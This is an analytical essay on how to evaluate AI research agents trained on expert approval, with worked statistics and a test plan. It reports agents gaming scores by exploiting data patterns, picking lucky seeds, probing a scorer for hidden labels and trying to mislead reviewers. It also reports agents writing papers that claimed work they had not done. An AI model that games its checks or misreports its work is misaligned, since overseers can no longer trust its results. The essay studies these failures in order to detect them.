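*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a small test of a related idea, in which a model is trained with labels that indicate how strict its evaluator is, then given the label for strict evaluation at test time. The model's average rate of wrongly agreeing with the user fell from 47.9% to 21.6%, but three of the nine training runs failed to overcome its original sycophancy. The researchers could identify the failed runs because their test had correct answers.

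Agents can also make progress on measurable alignment problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten such problems, but cautions that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It also notes that it checked for lost capabilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, so a method could have damaged others.

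### Breaking up the judgement

Another reply is to make the expert's job easier. The expert could judge parts of a safety assessment rather than the whole. In a debate, for example, two agents argue over whether a piece of research is flawed, and the expert only has to settle the point that decides the dispute.

Judging work in parts requires the parts to be easier to judge than the whole, which isn't guaranteed. In the small sycophancy pilot described earlier, annotators agreed less about one component than about the final verdict. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods assume one person can judge each part correctly. Some parts of a safety assessment will still be difficult to judge, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a real one.

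Someone also has to combine the verdicts correctly. Debate usually treats a claim as a chain of deductions, in which the conclusion follows if every step is right. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that may all depend on the same assumption, so combining them raises the same problem as the ten papers did.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can examine closely. A second agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies, and the score would depend on how well it did. This would leave fewer results to combine, but a false assumption behind all the original papers could carry over into the new studies, because keeping it would help the second agent predict their conclusions.

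An agent can also look for omissions in another agent's work. The expert can easily confirm a reported omission, such as a research plan on sycophancy that doesn't test responses to evidence, but has no comparable way to check a report that nothing is missing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues point out that most research on helping human evaluators hasn't tested whether the help works against subtle, misleading errors. These are the errors that training on approval is likely to leave behind.

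### Are earnest agents worse than human researchers?

A more optimistic reply is that human researchers have the same weaknesses. They write for reviewers' approval and share assumptions with their colleagues, yet science has made progress. Agents that earnestly try to get the right answer might do no worse. Companies also have commercial reasons to make agents good at ordinary science, which many alignment experiments closely resemble.

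This reply holds only if training produces agents that try to be right, rather than agents that are good at looking right. Ruling out scheming doesn't establish this, because an agent can exploit its reward without a hidden long-term objective. The agents' mistakes must also be varied enough for some agents to catch what others miss, and thousands of copies of one model may provide less variety than a much smaller group of human researchers. Finally, there must be time for later results to correct the mistakes that remain, as there usually has been in human science.

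*The Ideation-Execution Gap* is one of the few direct comparisons of AI and human work, and it supports only part of this reply. Once researchers had carried out the ideas, the AI ideas were not significantly worse than the human ones. But reviewers had overestimated the effectiveness of the AI ideas by 1.88 points, and of the human ideas by only 0.05. In that study, AI work was harder to judge in advance than human work of similar quality, and a reward based on the reviewers' first scores would have favoured the AI work.

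## Testing research agents on evidence the reward did not use

When an agent is trained on expert approval, a rise in approval shows only that it learned to win approval. To find out whether the research improved, the trainer needs evidence that had no influence on the policy. Likewise, if the trainer uses a test to choose a checkpoint, a random seed or a method, they need a different test to evaluate that choice.

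Selecting the highest score inflates results even when nobody cheats. Suppose an agent tries 150 equally good methods, and random error gives each measured score a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be about 5 points above the true value. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) describes this problem in agents that revise their work over many rounds and keep any version with a higher noisy score. Independent re-evaluation showed that the recorded gains came from random error rather than improvement.

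The available tests catch different problems.

| Test | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the run with new random seeds | Lucky results | Shortcuts that work every time |
| Unused examples from the same dataset | Fitting to particular examples | Shortcuts that run through the whole dataset |
| A new dataset | Dependence on the original data | Anything that both datasets fail to measure |
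| A larger model or a production trial | Methods that only work at small scale | Gains smaller than the noise |
| Blind grading by experts who supplied no rewards | Quirks of the training graders | Errors that most experts share |
| Running the planned experiment | Plans that only look convincing | Whether a different experiment was needed |

### Nine agents on one research problem

In the 2026 Anthropic study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a problem with a measurable answer. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. The performance gap recovered (PGR) used the weak model's score as its baseline and the strong model's score after training on the true labels as its ceiling.

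Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, shared their findings, and reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

The agents never had direct access to the test labels. They sent predictions to a separate server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR). But they could submit predictions as often as they liked and keep whatever scored best, so the researchers acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set. The PGR of 0.97 shows that agents can raise a visible score very efficiently, but further tests were needed to determine whether they had found a generally useful method.

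For the first of these, the researchers applied two of the agents' ideas to new datasets, one of maths solutions and one of computer programs. They retuned the settings but left the methods unchanged. The idea with the highest PGR worked on both datasets. The other worked on maths but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker there.

The researchers then tried one of the top methods, which had reached a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they hadn't drawn out the larger model's preferences well enough for the method to use them. The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit, and it didn't test the method that reached 0.97. It does show that a high score on small models doesn't guarantee a measurable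 gain at production scale.

### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents exploited patterns in the data. The maths task was to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and one agent found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. It could therefore label each solution by whether it gave that answer, without using the weak model.

Majority-vote rewards work because of this regularity, and relying on it is a reasonable way to label maths problems. Here it defeated the purpose of finding a way to learn from a weak supervisor. A method with a hidden dependence on voting would not help with research plans in which the popular choice of control is wrong.

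Testing on somewhat different data didn't expose the problem. According to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, high-scoring ideas that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also did well on test questions from other competitions or harder levels. The training data and the test shared the flaw that these ideas exploited.

Other agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Some used the scorer's replies to learn about the hidden labels. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they fixed one weakness, the agents found another. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

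How much agents overfit also depends on their instructions and on what they can access. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), researchers gave Claude-based agents access to validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate held-out data. The paper suggests testing for overfitting by having a fresh agent reproduce the method without access to the validation data. If the gain came from peculiarities of that data, it should disappear.

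*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that experimenters score the final work themselves on data the agents never touched, and report the gap between that score and the agents' score. The researchers also wrote down their predictions before the transfer test. They expected one agent's solution to transfer badly, but its core algorithm transferred best, so skimming the code would have been a poor substitute for the test.

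A second set of tasks can serve the same purpose when agents improve software rather than a model. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) let several optimisers improve an agent's setup on one set of tasks, then introduced a second set. One optimiser, GEPA, made strong gains on the first set that did not carry over to the second.

### Ten alignment failures with held-out benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes Anthropic's study of ten measurable alignment problems. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods for a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per method on one GPU. Three to five benchmark scores served as proxies for the problem. The researchers reserved another benchmark from the start and never told the agents it existed. The table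 shows six of the ten problems.

| Problem | Proxies the agents optimised | Held-out test | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | SycophancyEval (two parts), ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench | New data, with pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | HarmBench, JailbreakBench (two parts) | StrongREJECT | A new kind of attack and a different grader |
| Following instructions hidden in data | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust (two parts) | InjecAgent | The model now uses tools |
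| Deception | MASK (three parts) | DeceptionBench | A new incentive to deceive |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI (two measures), InstrumentalEval | More MACHIAVELLI games | New games from the same benchmark |
| Privacy violations | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | GDPR part of PrivaCI-Bench | A new regulation |

The last two held-out tests come from the same benchmarks as some of the proxies, so success on them is weaker evidence than success on InjecAgent.

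For each proxy, the researchers calculated a PGR with a perfect score as the ceiling. They combined the k results, c₁ to cₖ, with a geometric mean:

S = (c₁ · c₂ · … · cₖ)^(1/k)

If a method closes 50% of the gap on two proxies and 4% on a third, S is about 0.22, while the ordinary average would be 0.35. A method that closes none of the gap on one proxy scores 0, so an agent can't succeed by exploiting a single benchmark. In a separate comparison, methods developed against only one benchmark did not generalise.

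The agents' highest-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten held-out tests. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose which leading method to study further. They note that this turned the held-out benchmark into a validation set, so they used Petri, an automated auditing tool, for the final test. In Petri, one model invents new scenarios and converses with the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every problem and conversation length. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

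This is good evidence that the methods changed behaviour beyond the benchmarks the agents had optimised for. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so any blind spot it has would affect every audit.

Another limit is that a held-out test helps with an omission only if it measures what the proxies left out. In the sycophancy tests, the proxies and the held-out benchmark all measure whether the model gives in or flatters. Ma and colleagues found that training a model not to yield can also stop it from correcting itself when given evidence. A method with this side effect could score well on every sycophancy benchmark in the table.

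The agents are unlikely to add the missing measurement themselves. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports that an agent given a metric to optimise never questioned it, partly because it was allowed to change only the training settings. Reporting several metrics and having people check the work between runs reduced the problem but did not solve it.

To check for lost capabilities, Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 200 instruction-following prompts. They rejected a method only if its confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. With samples this small, a score had to drop by more than about 11 to 13 points for the method to be rejected. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but all ten passed. Each drop could be noise, but if training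 had no effect, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. That figure assumes independent runs, and some shared a target model. Even so, the results together suggest that training did impair instruction-following and that the samples were too small for the check to detect it.

In one later experiment, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 used Petri as the score to optimise. They tested more than 50 ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the agents selected the method by its Petri score, so that score can't independently confirm that the method works.

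A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in the main runs (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent re-ran the same model in the hope of a higher score. In others, it tried to imitate a benchmark's format or mislead the reviewer. None of the reported methods was flagged, but the count includes only cheating that the monitor could detect.

### How far the comparison with human researchers goes

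Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had written about one of the problems. Each person had up to eight hours. Chen's team then implemented each idea and trained it with three random seeds.

The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method scored higher than the best human method on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human method. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the researchers were paid $150.

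But the agents received a score after every attempt, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is biased upward. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison, but it supports their narrower claim that agents can search through far more candidate methods than people can.

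In another 30 runs, the agents started from a human idea and did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. For problems with good benchmarks, human direction may therefore add little at the start of the search. People still had to choose the problems, the benchmarks and the held-out tests.

### When the authors grade the agent

Agents can search this quickly only when they have a score to optimize. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced shadow evaluations to test agents on open questions. An agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

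The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's persona into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is losing accuracy on new data. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional funds for computing.

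The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the literature reviews impressive and the initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The agents also completed all the engineering, apart from a fault in the surrounding software that people had to fix. From the records, Kirgis and colleagues identified five failure modes:

1. **Poor judgement of the standard for publication.** The agents dismissed hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, then presented the negative results as substantial findings.
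2. **Uncreative responses to problems.** When reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of finding a better experiment.
3. **Ineffective backtracking.** They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never started again from a new idea.
4. **Poor awareness of resources.** Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.
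5. **Instruction drift.** They gradually stopped following rules about exploration time and paper length.

The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. This contrasts with the weak-to-strong study, where the agents could query a numerical score at any time.

The agents' AI self-review never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human authors. AI review therefore looks promising as a reward for research, although both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally accurate. One outside AI reviewer did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

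Two cases are too few to establish a success rate. If agents could produce an acceptable paper on 78% of such questions, two failures in a row would still occur about 5% of the time, since 0.22² ≈ 0.05. The detailed reviews and records are more informative than the count, but they cover only two questions, and the research team chose both.

The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Nobody gave human researchers the same question and six days, so the study doesn't compare agents with people under equal conditions. A repeat of the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced many of the same failures, so a simple software fault is an unlikely explanation.

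In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) reduce the role of opinion by removing the new method from a published paper's code, asking an agent to invent one, and scoring the result with the paper's own evaluation scripts. An agent based on GPT-5, an older model, beat the supplied baselines in only 1 of 15 runs, though in a single run it also surpassed the published method. Agents can call the scorer while they work, so a winning method would still need a test on fresh data.

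### Checking a paper against its records

An agent also leaves code and logs that an auditor can compare with the claims in its finished paper. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 proposed problems, producing 135 papers. None met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

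The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents. It passed 11 of its own 15 papers on integrity, more than it passed for any other agent. This may be accurate, but a second judge should check it. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the papers with a different model. The agents' developers ranked in the same order, but twice as many papers passed, so the ranking looks more trustworthy than the pass rate.

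Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A check that searched the files for the reported number would have accepted 87–95% of these errors, so an auditor has to establish which run produced the number.

The automatic checker traces claims by comparing the text around each one with the labels in the result files. Human annotators judged 78 of the 85 claims it certified to be traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84–97%). Most of the claims it couldn't certify were traceable too, so an auditor should treat uncertified claims as unchecked rather than false. Even a number traced to the correct run can come from a badly designed experiment.

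### A test plan for the sycophancy experiments

Suppose a trainer has rewarded a policy for sycophancy plans that experts approve, and wants to know whether the plans now lead to better conclusions. A reasonable test would go as follows:

1. Before training, reserve some research proposals and some experts. Use neither for rewards, rubrics, judge updates or the choice of checkpoint.
2. Write down which checkpoint to test and what will count as success.
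3. Have the original and trained models write plans for the reserved proposals. Put all the plans in the same style and have the reserved experts compare them without a rubric.
4. Run a random sample of the plans on training methods whose effects are already known, and count how many reach the right conclusion.
5. Audit further plans at random for hidden flaws, and trace the numbers in any finished reports to their runs.

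The fourth step supplies the ground truth that expert approval lacks. Ma and colleagues' two Llama-3.1 runs are suitable test cases because both reduced yielding but only one harmed updating on evidence. Both runs would count as successes under a plan that measures only yielding, so a plan must also measure updating to distinguish them, whatever the experts thought of it. The test covers only side effects that the trainer already knows about, so the experts' open-ended comparison is still useful.

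The sample must be large enough to detect the expected improvement. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of outputs needed from each system is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Telling a success rate of 60% from one of 50% takes 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 judged outputs per system. At the review times and costs that Si and colleagues recorded, the 770 reviews for two systems would take about 410 hours and cost $19,250. Telling 70% from 50% takes about 91 outputs per system.

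The formula holds only if outcomes are independent. If the trainer collects five plans for each proposal and their outcomes correlate at 0.1, the required sample size rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.1, to 539 per system. Collecting one plan for each of many proposals is therefore better than collecting many plans for a few.

Audits for rare flaws need a different calculation. Suppose the auditors examine 100 random plans and find no errors. The highest error rate p that is still compatible with this result at the 95% level satisfies

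(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.03. Among 100,000 plans, 3,000 could still be flawed. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 audits without an error.

This assumes that the auditors notice every flaw. If they catch only 44%, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, 100 clean audits are consistent with an error rate of almost 7%. If they never notice that a plan fails to test responses to evidence, that flaw could occur at any rate, no matter how many audits are clean. The trainer can measure how often the auditors notice flaws by mixing in plans with known flaws, including that one, and counting how many they find.
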